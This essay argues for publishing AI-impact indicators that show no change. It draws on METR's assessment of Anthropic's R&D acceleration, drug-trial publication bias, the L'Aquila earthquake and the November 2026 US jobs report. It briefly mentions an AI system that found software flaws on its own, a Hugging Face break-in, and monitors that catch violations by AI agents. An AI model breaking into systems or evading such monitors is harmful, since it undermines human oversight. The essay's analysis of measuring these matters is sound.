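Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at publicly available models could reasonably have seen one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in the pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which makes that view much harder to defend.

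METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The forecasts are particularly important because Anthropic based its November decision on expectations. As Zinner points out, the company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

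Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since speeding up competitors could increase the danger the threshold is about. Giving an outside evaluator access to the evidence partly solves the problem, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

That trust has some basis. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models, and it had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. It revealed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports two limits on METR's independence. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose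 future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would probably not have settled whether the true factor was above or below 2. But it would have let outsiders see that the number was changing.

### Whether danger is still arriving ahead of capability

In spring 2026, comparing the AI 2027 scenario with real events seemed to show dangers arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. By April, a public tracker of 53 of the scenario's predictions listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. The tracker's maintainer thought most capability predictions were running late, while predictions about safety, security and governance were holding up much better. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* also puts safety problems ahead of the scenario, by 12 to 18 months, and capabilities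 roughly on schedule.

The tracker's most prominent example was Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before an AI system does so in the scenario. But finding flaws is itself a capability, and if the tracker had classified it as one, the contrast between early dangers and late capabilities would have been weaker.

Predictions that AI will behave dangerously are also easier to fulfil than predictions about a test score or a company's revenue, which come true only when the number reaches a set level. One striking example can confirm a prediction of dangerous behaviour, and with many models in use, someone is likely to find one early. The tracker's totals also leave room for doubt, because it rated only four predictions as behind, while 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable.

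By November, capability was no longer lagging behind the scenario in AI research. Mowshowitz judged the speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario, and Lifland and colleagues put the lead at five months. Both relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the two estimates are not independent. Other capability measures were advancing at about 75% of the scenario's pace on average in July.

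The claim that dangers arrived early has held up better. The Hugging Face break-in is a far more serious example than most of those available in April. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* also attributed the slow public response to the lack of a major public incident, an explanation that became much harder to defend after July.

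## Arguments for and against publishing indicators that show no change

Few writers on AI have directly debated whether a public record should include indicators that show no change. Most of the evidence comes from other fields. Medical researchers have measured what happens when disappointing results stay out of journals, and earthquake scientists and security officials have seen public messages about danger go badly wrong.

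### False alarms in a list of movers

Suppose a research group follows 40 indicators, none of which is changing, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in any month. On average, two will cross each month (40 × 0.05), or 24 in a year. If the group publishes only the indicators that crossed, its readers will see about 24 signs of change in a year when nothing changed. If it publishes all 480 readings, they can work out that about 5% crossed, which is what chance alone would produce.

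A list of only the indicators that moved is still misleading when some of the changes are real. Suppose two of the 40 indicators really have changed, and each now has an 80% chance of crossing its threshold each month. Over the year, those two will cross about 19 times and the other 38 will cross about 23 times by chance, so more than half of the published entries will be false alarms. Readers may not be able to identify the two real changes by their repeated appearances, because successive readings often share data, which can make false alarms repeat too.

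In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal imagined an extreme version of this. Journals would be filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the 95% that find nothing would sit in researchers' file drawers (as recounted in Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

The group could avoid much of the problem without publishing any flat readings. It could set stricter thresholds, or state that two of its 40 indicators moved this month, which is enough to make readers suspect the changes were due to chance. Publishing that count is a good minimum, but readers couldn't check it or tell whether the other 38 stayed flat because nothing happened or because the measurements were too poor to detect a change.

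### Missing antidepressant trials

Medicine is an unusually good place to test for selective reporting, because drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

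| FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them.

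Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs, after new rules began requiring companies to register trials and report results. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. By the later study's count, accurate reporting of negative trials had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved. The rules may have helped, though the newer trials were also about three times as large. Journals published both positive trials of one drug, vilazodone, but none of its five negative ones.

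Even in the complete data, the newer antidepressants worked better than a placebo. Selective reporting made a real effect look bigger, and it could do the same to the effects of AI. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of selective reporting in the treatment of 40 conditions.

If a commentator leaves out the US unemployment rate, readers can still look it up, whereas the 22 missing drug trials were hard for any doctor to find. The medical comparison fits data held by AI companies much better. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) point out that only AI providers can gather reliable data on how much people use AI, and that these providers benefit when people assume that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the law to give researchers access to these data.

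### How economists judge null results

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested whether economists rate a study lower for finding no effect. The team invited 14,087 researchers at leading institutions, and 480 took part. Each read descriptions of four studies and estimated how likely a particular journal was to publish them. A description gave, at random, either a large, statistically significant result or one close to zero. Everything else about the study stayed the same, including the precision of the estimate.

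One description was of a trial that gave $8,000 to students from poor families. In one version the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the 95% confidence intervals are equally wide, at about 0.9 to 12.3 points and −4.6 to 6.8 points. The near-zero result is useful to a government deciding whether to pay for a similar scheme, because it makes a gain of more than about seven points unlikely.

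The economists thought the versions with no significant effect were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a reduction of about a quarter. They also rated these studies as less important and of lower quality. Journal editors had much the same view as PhD students. In another experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers judged the null results to be much less precise, even though the standard errors were identical.

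The penalty grew by another 6.3 points when the description mentioned that experts had predicted a large effect. For anyone tracking AI, the penalty should shrink in that case, because an indicator that shows no change is most informative when experts expected a large one.

These were guesses about hypothetical papers from the 3.4% of researchers who replied, so they don't measure how often editors reject null results. They also suggest that publishing has limits, because if trained economists mistake a precise null result for an imprecise one, other readers may well take a flat reading for a failed measurement. In a summary of the work, Chopra (2023) suggests that journals could assess studies before the results are known. Similarly, the publishers of an indicator record could choose the indicators, and the space each will get, before anyone has seen the readings.

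### A baseline that nobody chose afterwards

A reading published today, even if it shows no change, gives later readers something to compare with. Suppose the share of job adverts open to beginners is 50% when a record starts, rises to 55% a year later, returns to 50% and then falls to 48%. Someone who wants to show that AI is destroying opportunities can measure from the peak and report a 13% fall, although the share has fallen only 4% since the record started. If the record named its baseline at the outset, it is harder to choose a different starting point to exaggerate the fall.

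Earthquake research shows how much trouble a missing baseline can cause. After an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila in April 2009, the Italian government asked scientists from nine countries to review the state of forecasting. The executive summary of their findings, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, 2009), covers many supposed warning signs, such as changes in groundwater and releases of radon gas. It reports no convincing evidence that any of them could reliably signal an approaching earthquake.

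The difficulty arose partly because researchers had tended to publish their successes, so nobody knew how often an earthquake came without the sign. Many had also never taken measurements in quiet periods, which are the only way to learn how often the sign appears without an earthquake. If radon rose in the week before eight of ten earthquakes but also rises in 80% of ordinary weeks, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rise gives no warning.

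Researchers can reconstruct past values of many economic indicators from official archives, so an early record of these mainly preserves the choice of baseline and threshold. Publishing flat readings at the time is most valuable for measurements that cannot be repeated later, such as how much people trust AI in 2026 or how a model performs before its developer withdraws it.

### Holding both sides to their predictions

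Suppose an alarmed forecaster predicts that AI will push US unemployment above 10% by the end of 2028, and a sceptical one predicts that AI will never noticeably affect it. An ordinary unemployment rate at the end of 2028 would show that the alarmed forecaster was wrong, but only a sustained rise that researchers could trace to AI would show that the sceptic was wrong. A publisher who reports only changes can therefore reveal the sceptic's mistake but never the alarmed forecaster's, while one who reports only flat readings can reveal the alarmed forecaster's mistake but never the sceptic's.

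Goodger and Wierzbicka say AI companies are backpedalling on their predictions of a "jobpocalypse", at a time when total employment figures show little displacement. The figures may not be why the companies are backpedalling, but without them the public would have had little basis for judging either the companies' earlier position or their current one.

This benefit depends on forecasters naming a quantity and a date. A record-keeper can't fairly count a flat reading against someone who predicts that AI will transform work "eventually". Flat readings in the early years are also weak support for a sceptic, because most people on both sides expect little movement then.

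### Reporting zero

A record may have no entry for a month because nothing changed, because nobody looked, or because someone looked but didn't report what they found. Public health officials have long dealt with this problem through *zero reporting*. Countries watching for polio, for example, ask selected hospitals and clinics to report regularly on children with sudden limp paralysis, and to send in a zero if they have seen none.

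Suppose 100 clinics are meant to report each week, five of them have seen a case, and a fifth of all clinics fail to report for unrelated reasons. If clinics report only cases, four reports arrive and 96 clinics are silent, one of which has seen a case. If clinics must also report zeros, another 76 reports arrive and only 20 clinics are silent, which makes it much easier for officials to telephone them all.

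A clerk may report zero cases every week out of habit, without asking the doctors. Polio surveillance guards against this by also counting paralysis cases that aren't polio. Other illnesses cause the same kind of paralysis, so a country that is looking properly should find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If it finds almost none, its reports of zero polio cases are weak evidence that polio is absent.

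The argument also applies well to reports of dangerous behaviour by AI. A developer that reported zero serious break-ins by its agents would be more convincing if it also reported the minor violations its monitors had caught, because these would show that the monitors were working.

### "No change" and "no danger" at L'Aquila

People may take "no change" to mean "no danger". The L'Aquila earthquake shows that this confusion can be deadly, though it is easy to draw the wrong lesson from that case.

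Small tremors began around L'Aquila in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count of 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. On 30 March a stronger shock frightened the city, and the next day the civil protection department brought a national commission of experts there for a one-hour meeting. According to *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015), the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had told a local official by telephone that the meeting was a "media operation" to reassure the public.

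At the meeting, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi called a repeat of the great earthquake of 1703 unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out. But the public heard Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, tell a television journalist that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they discharged energy, an idea most scientists reject. When the journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed. He gave the interview before the meeting, but it aired afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The commission did not issue its usual written statement, and Boschi said nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

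Families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong shock. After one on the evening of 5 April, the surgeon Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to leave their flat. The official assurances persuaded him to stay. A few hours later the main earthquake brought down the building, killing his wife and daughter. The anthropological study *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (Ciccozzi, 2014) attributes some of the deaths to the combination of the earthquake, the collapse of the houses, and the false reassurance that led people to abandon the old custom.

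In 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had assessed and communicated the risk badly, though many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted all six scientists, but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths in the case and cut his sentence to two years. Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014) describes the reduced sentence as suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed these outcomes in November 2015.

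According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the appeal judges accepted that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but they blamed De Bernardinis alone. A prosecutor at the highest court argued that the experts' message that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen was "neutral" and therefore not reassuring, and that it should have made De Bernardinis more cautious.

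L'Aquila is therefore a poor example of the harm done by publishing a reading that shows no change, because the public heard an official's false claim instead of the experts' finding in their own words. A prompt written statement that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible might have given Vittorini a reason to follow the custom he had grown up with.

Such a statement could still have misled people if it had reported only that the risk had not changed. L'Aquila was among the areas with the highest expected shaking on Italy's 2004 hazard map, so an unchanged risk was still high. An indicator reading that gives only the change from a baseline likewise omits how dangerous the baseline is.

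The experts' finding may also have been wrong. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia called it "scientifically false" to claim that a cluster of tremors doesn't change the probability of a large earthquake. A 1988 Italian study found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in such clusters are followed by a major earthquake within several days. That is a small chance, but Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, put the short-term increase in risk at 100-fold to nearly 1,000-fold.

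Jordan's commission responded to the disaster by recommending that the authorities inform the public continuously, including when the probability of a large earthquake was low, so that people would get used to seeing it vary and would understand a warning better. This recommendation is the closest thing in any field to an official endorsement of publishing uneventful readings, but it rests more on expert judgement than on trials. Mizrahi (2024), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, wrote that researchers still needed to test systematically how best to communicate unlikely but disastrous events.

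The same misreading happens with AI, though so far with less at stake. Yale found that the mix of occupations had not shifted much, and Datamation reported this under a headline saying AI "hasn't dented US jobs". A reader could easily go further and conclude that AI is harmless. The risk of such misreadings is a strong reason to state what a flat result doesn't cover, but a weak reason to withhold the result, since people will then hear about it from someone less careful.

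### The colour-coded terrorism alert

People may also stop paying attention to a status that never seems to change. From 2002 to 2011, for example, the United States rated the risk of a terrorist attack on a five-colour scale from green (low) to red (severe). By December 2010 officials had changed the level 16 times but had never set it below yellow, according to Security Magazine (2010).

A government task force reviewed the system in 2009. Its report, reproduced on the website Security Debrief, found public indifference at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* blames the constant yellow and orange warnings for making people complacent. Even an article about the system, *13 years later, still a ways to go on sharing terrorist threats*, misremembered the level after the system had ended. It said the level had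 been orange for several years, but the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System Review* shows that in December 2010 the national level was yellow and only flights were at orange.

However, the alert differed from a flat indicator in several ways, any of which could explain why people ignored it. It changed every six or seven months on average. Officials set it by judgement, often without explaining why, and some critics suspected them of using it politically. It also gave people no action to take, and Schneier (2009) argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert which creates dread without suggesting a response is ineffective.

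The task force thought the idea of an alert system had "enduring merit" and recommended fewer levels. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force also wanted a raised level to drop back within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Having studied the system's failure, the task force wanted a normal level that officials would actually use. If a scale's lowest two levels are never used, people can't learn from it that things are normal.

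It also matters who ignores the reading. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) notes that the task force named two main audiences, the public and institutions. Most people can safely ignore a flat chart of AI incidents for years, provided that some specialists keep watching it and can get everyone's attention when it changes. The case against publishing would be stronger if flat readings made people slower to respond to a real change. The American experience is compatible with that, but nobody has shown that it happens.

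### Waiting for measured harm

Flat statistics can also give governments an excuse to do nothing until it is too late. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

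Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that governments which insist on strong evidence before regulating will neglect some risks, and they compare this insistence to the tactics tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They want early rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for developers to assess risks and report what they find. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread over decades, oppose drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they also want governments to prioritize gathering evidence. People on both sides of the dispute over whether to wait for strong evidence before regulating therefore have reasons to want a public record.

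Waiting for unemployment figures to move before preparing a response can do great harm. Suppose AI adds 50,000 people a month to the unemployed, the increase takes about nine months to show up in the national rate, and a retraining programme takes two years to set up. If the government starts work only after the rate moves, the programme will open when 1.65 million people have lost their jobs, compared with about 450,000 if it had been ready beforehand.

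Withholding indicators that show no change would do little to prevent this delay, because official agencies publish employment figures anyway and anyone who wants to postpone action can quote them. Campaigners who left these figures out of their own records would also lose credibility when opponents pointed out the omission. The delay comes from a rule, usually unstated, that nobody should act until a lagging indicator moves.

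Earthquake forecasters need a different rule, because their probabilities stay low even shortly before a disaster. The international commission recommended setting thresholds for different actions in advance, supported by an analysis of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × loss the precaution would prevent

With a 2% chance of a major earthquake, a precaution is worthwhile if its burden is less than 2% of the loss it would prevent. Sleeping in a car for a few nights could easily meet that test for a family in an old stone building, but evacuating the whole city might not. 49 out of 50 such evacuations would prove unnecessary.

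The same reasoning applies to AI and jobs. Designing an emergency income scheme costs little, so flat employment figures are a poor reason to postpone that work. They are a reasonable argument for postponing the payments themselves, which would cost a great deal.

No indicator can settle how much risk is acceptable. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) argues that this is a political decision and that nobody had made it for L'Aquila before the earthquake. Dolce was one of the acquitted scientists, so he has an interest in placing the responsibility with politicians, but the European Commission had also treated acceptable risk as a political decision in 2000.

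### Choosing only the flat indicators

Publishing only the indicators that show no change can mislead readers, just as publishing only those that moved can. In July 2026, six of the Stanford lab's twelve indicators of economic transformation were neutral and six gave some evidence for it. A writer could have quoted only the neutral six and described the economy as unchanged, or only the other six and described it as on the verge of transformation, using accurate figures in both cases.

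Insensitive measurements make it especially easy to compile a list of indicators that show no change. Suppose AI is affecting ten quantities, but each measurement has only a 20% chance of detecting the effect. On average, eight of the ten will show no change. Listed together, those eight look like overwhelming evidence that AI has no effect, even though each measurement was likely to miss a real one.

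People have different reasons to report indicators selectively. Turner and colleagues note that selective reporting can make a drug look safer as well as more effective. An AI company might likewise prefer to publicise rising test scores and measures of danger that show no change. A sceptical columnist might prefer to publicise flat test scores, and a campaigner for regulation might prefer measures that show rising danger.

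A record that keeps every indicator it started with largely answers the objection that indicators are selected. It doesn't answer it completely, because somebody still has to choose the initial list. Asking people who disagree about AI to choose that list together would help.

### Live dashboards and limited attention

Goodger and Wierzbicka propose a permanent European Union unit to track AI's effect on work. It would belong to the European Commission's employment department and publish live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. They hope that systematic monitoring will help governments avoid both "excessive hype and excessive caution". A live dashboard shows every indicator, including those that have not changed.

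The proposal draws on a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, officials and campaigners ranked possible indicators. They gave priority to four:

- vacancies for junior staff;
- exposure to AI and adoption of it in different occupations;
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused;
- labour's share of GDP.

The short list is as important as the live updates. If a record had 40 indicators and none were changing, a reader would have to look through 19 flat readings for every false alarm, and most people would give up. Frequent updates also make false alarms more likely, since testing every month instead of once a year gives each indicator twelve chances to produce one.

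Readers' limited attention is a good reason to keep flat readings off the front page. A newspaper or an annual digest has to be selective, and nobody expects it to print 480 numbers. The full list can follow the summary, where uninterested readers can easily skip it, as long as the summary gives the number of indicators and how many changed.

It can also justify dropping an indicator. If a quantity would almost certainly stay flat whether or not AI was transforming the economy, reporting it every month takes up readers' time and may give them false comfort. The record-keeper should then announce that it is retiring the indicator, give the reason and the final reading, and not resume reporting it even if it later moves. Quietly omitting the indicator in flat months and bringing it back when it jumps would again produce a list of only the indicators that moved.

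Publishing a reading can also be dangerous. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research because it might speed up other developers, and some security measurements could help attackers. But the danger depends on what others can learn from the figure, and they can learn as much from one that stayed flat as from one that moved, so a company can't use security to justify withholding only the unwelcome figures.

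## Writing and maintaining an entry that reports no change

An indicator record that includes every flat reading can still mislead readers if its entries contain only the words "no change". Readers also need to know what the publisher measured, how large a change the measurement could have missed, and whether anyone had expected a change.

### What an entry should contain

| Field | What to write | The problem if it is missing |
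|---|---|---|
| Definition | The exact quantity, the population it covers and the unit | The publisher can switch to a similar quantity unnoticed |
| Source and date | Who measured it, and in which edition of the data | Readers cannot find the original figure after a revision |
| Baseline and threshold | The comparison level and the departure that counts as change, both fixed beforehand | The publisher can choose them to suit the reading |
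| Reading | The number, with the level as well as the change | "No change" from a dangerous level sounds reassuring |
| Detection limit | The smallest real change that the measurement would probably reveal | A weak measurement looks like strong evidence |
| Rival predictions | Dated forecasts from people who expect fast change and people who expect slow change | Nobody can tell whose view the reading counts against |
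| When flat readings start to count | The date by which fast change should have become visible | "It's only delayed" remains an excuse forever |
| Next update | The date of the next reading | A neglected indicator looks like a flat one |
| Revision history | Every earlier value, with dates and reasons | Readers may think an early figure was final |

The rival predictions are usually the hardest field to fill in. Many people have strong views about AI and jobs, but few have forecast a particular statistic for a particular month. When nobody has, the accurate entry is "none recorded". If the publisher worked out a prediction on someone's behalf after seeing the figure, the reading would look like a test of that person's views, which they never agreed to.

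### Three ways to word a flat reading

| Wording | What it commits the publisher to | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "No effect" | AI changed the quantity by exactly zero | Any real effect, however small |
| "No evidence of an effect" | Nothing anyone has found points to an effect | Any relevant evidence, including other people's |
| "No change larger than X detected" | A particular measurement did not show a change of that size | An error in the measurement or the calculation |

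No survey can establish that there is "no effect." The phrase "no evidence of an effect" sounds more careful, but it would be true even if nobody had looked, so readers can't tell from it whether the search was thorough. It can also be too strong. A publisher who wrote it about AI and American jobs in 2026 would be dismissing the Stanford payroll data on young workers, which are evidence of an effect, though not proof.

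The third wording is the most useful because readers can check it and it makes no claim about causes. X should be the detection limit, which is larger than the threshold. The entry should explain this limit: "No change detected. The survey would probably have detected a change of X or more."

### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The financial data firm FactSet had predicted a gain of 90,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists in a Dow Jones survey had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), so an entry should name the forecast it uses.

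Most headlines about November's US payrolls reported a loss of jobs. *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics called payroll employment "essentially unchanged". The bureau's description is better because the change was within the survey's margin of error. Each month the bureau surveys roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for about a quarter of payroll jobs. It puts the 90% confidence interval for the monthly change at plus or minus 122,000, so the interval for November runs from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000.

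That range includes zero, so the survey does not show that employment fell. It also includes the 90,000 that forecasters expected, so they could have been right about the true change even though they were wrong about the number the bureau would publish.

The bureau words its reports consistently from month to month. It wrote that employment had "changed little" in December 2025, when the estimated gain was 50,000, and that employment "rose" in October 2026, when the estimated gain was 165,000, which is above the threshold. A publisher who follows such a rule must describe a small fall in the same terms as an equally small rise.

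An entry can also compare a figure with a recent average instead of with zero. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) compares the loss of 6,000 jobs with the average gain over the previous twelve months, which was 67,000. November was 73,000 below that average, a difference still within the margin of error. But a month earlier the twelve-month average was only 48,000. It rose mainly because October 2025, when employers cut 140,000 jobs, dropped out of the twelve months and was replaced by a month with a gain of 144,000. An indicator can therefore look worse against a rolling average because of something that happened a year ago.

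Economists disagreed about the report partly because they had different baselines. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, which leaves employers few people to hire. Weinberg considers job growth near zero normal. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring.

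Neither needed AI to explain the figure, and the details don't suggest that AI caused it. The largest losses were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 22,000 among couriers and messengers, jobs that involve little of the work language models can do. The bureau found little or no change in any major industry. Manufacturers of semiconductors and electronic components, which gain from spending on AI, added 3,000 jobs. The roughly 21,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in November are about a sixth of the margin of error.

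Even a large effect of AI on employment would be hard to recognise in one month's data. Suppose AI were removing 100,000 jobs a month while everything else added 67,000, so that employment was falling by 33,000. If sampling error were the only source of variation, a reading of −6,000 would be about 1.5 times as likely as it would be if AI had no effect and employment were growing by 67,000. The flat reading would therefore be slight evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Since strikes, interest rates and many other things also affect payrolls, the true ratio is probably closer to 1.

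A complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Monthly change in US nonfarm payroll jobs, seasonally adjusted. Excludes farm workers and most self-employed people |
| Source and date | Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation* for November 2026, release USDL-26-1747, 4 December 2026 |
| Baseline and threshold | Zero; 122,000 in either direction |
| Reading | −6,000 (flat, preliminary). Unemployment rate: 4.0% |
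| Detection limit | About 184,000 |
| Rival predictions | None about AI recorded beforehand. FactSet's general forecast was +90,000 |
| When flat readings start to count | After the twelve months to December 2027, against forecasts that AI will remove at least 100,000 jobs a month during 2027 |
| Next update | 8 January 2027 |
| Revision history | First estimate. Two monthly revisions and an annual one to come |
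| Summary | No change detected. The survey would probably have detected a gain or loss of 184,000 jobs or more. The figure reflects all causes, not only AI |

As with the unemployment rate, the detection limit is the change that has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold. The threshold here is 122,000 and the standard error is about 74,000, so the detection limit is about 184,000 (122,000 + 0.84 × 74,000).

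The forecast of 100,000 lost jobs a month is only an example, but the same method would work for a real forecast. A loss of that size is below the monthly threshold, but it adds up to 1.2 million jobs over a year. The bureau corrects its estimates once a year using nearly complete tax records. Over the past ten years the average correction was 0.2% of employment, or about 320,000 jobs, so a shortfall of 1.2 million would be hard to miss. If employment kept growing by 67,000 a month throughout 2027, the forecaster would have to explain where an extra 1.2 million jobs had come from.

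### Logging revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each first estimate twice, once in each of the following two months, to add late replies and recalculate the seasonal adjustment. It says it publishes before those replies arrive because users want the earliest possible look at the labour market.

On 6 November 2026, it raised its estimates for August and September by a total of 84,000 jobs. Four weeks later it reversed more than half of that:

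| Month in 2026 | Estimate before 6 November | Estimate on 6 November | Estimate on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | +133,000 | +186,000 | No further monthly revision |
| September | +29,000 | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October | – | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November | – | – | −6,000 |

After the December revision, August and September together were only 27,000 above the earlier estimates. If someone maintaining a record had noted the upward revision in November as a sign of strength, and then overwritten September's figure in December, readers would have been left with a false impression and no way to correct it. A log should keep the old value and add the new one, the date and the reason.

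The entry should also show whether the revision changed the rating. With zero as the baseline, neither of these revisions did, since August was above the threshold before and after its revision and September was flat in all three versions. Other revisions have mattered much more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' public table of first, second and third estimates shows that June 2025 went from a gain of 147,000 jobs to a gain of 14,000, and then to a loss of 13,000. May 2025 stayed near 140,000 for two releases before dropping to 19,000. By the 2026 threshold, both months first counted as real gains and ended up flat. Questions about AI rarely need an answer within weeks, so a record about AI could include each figure immediately but wait for the third estimate before reporting that an indicator had moved.

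Two averages help readers judge how far to trust a first estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical information* explains that the mean revision shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, while the mean absolute revision, which ignores direction, shows how large revisions usually are. If one revision adds 50,000 jobs and the next removes 50,000, the mean is zero and the mean absolute revision is 50,000. Since 2003, the mean change from the first to the third estimate has been +8,000 jobs, but the mean absolute change has been 51,000.

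Estimates can have a small average error over the long run and still err in the same direction for months at a time. In 2025, ten of the months up to November had both a first and a third estimate, and the third was lower in all ten, by an average of 57,000. Anyone reading a first estimate that year should have expected it to be revised down.

The annual correction comes even later. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a preliminary correction of −79,000 to March 2026 employment. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction, which is measured from the third estimate, from the cumulative revision since the first estimate. Calculating the cumulative revision requires the first estimate, which is another reason never to overwrite it in the log.

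### One number or an itemised list

Some publishers combine several risks into a single number. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026, the Bulletin moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight, to 85 seconds. ITWeb reports that the reasons were nuclear tensions, climate change, failing international cooperation and the rapid development of AI. The clock doesn't show how many of the four seconds were due to AI, or whether AI alone would have moved it.

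The business school IMD's *AI Safety Clock* represents the risk from AI that acts outside human control. It takes account of how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how much it can do in the physical world and how it is regulated. IMD combines information from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds with expert judgement.

The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had reached 20 a year later, according to IMD (2025). In March 2026, IMD (2026) moved it to 18. It therefore moved nine minutes in its first year and two in the next six months, which makes the danger appear to be growing less than half as fast as before. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace from October 2025. These findings don't contradict each other, because the clock measures risk and METR measured test scores. But a minute on the clock has no defined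 size, so it isn't clear that the clock's movements in the two periods can be compared.

A combined number can also hide movements in opposite directions. IMD lists the European Union starting to enforce its AI law and the US government pressing AI companies to remove safeguards among the developments behind the 18-minute setting. IMD believes effective regulation could move the clock back. The two developments therefore presumably pushed it in opposite directions, but readers see only the net result.

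Clocks attract attention, and IMD says it wants to inform and stimulate discussion rather than dictate policy. A single number is reasonable for that purpose, but people who want to learn what has changed need the items it is based on, and a publisher can provide both.

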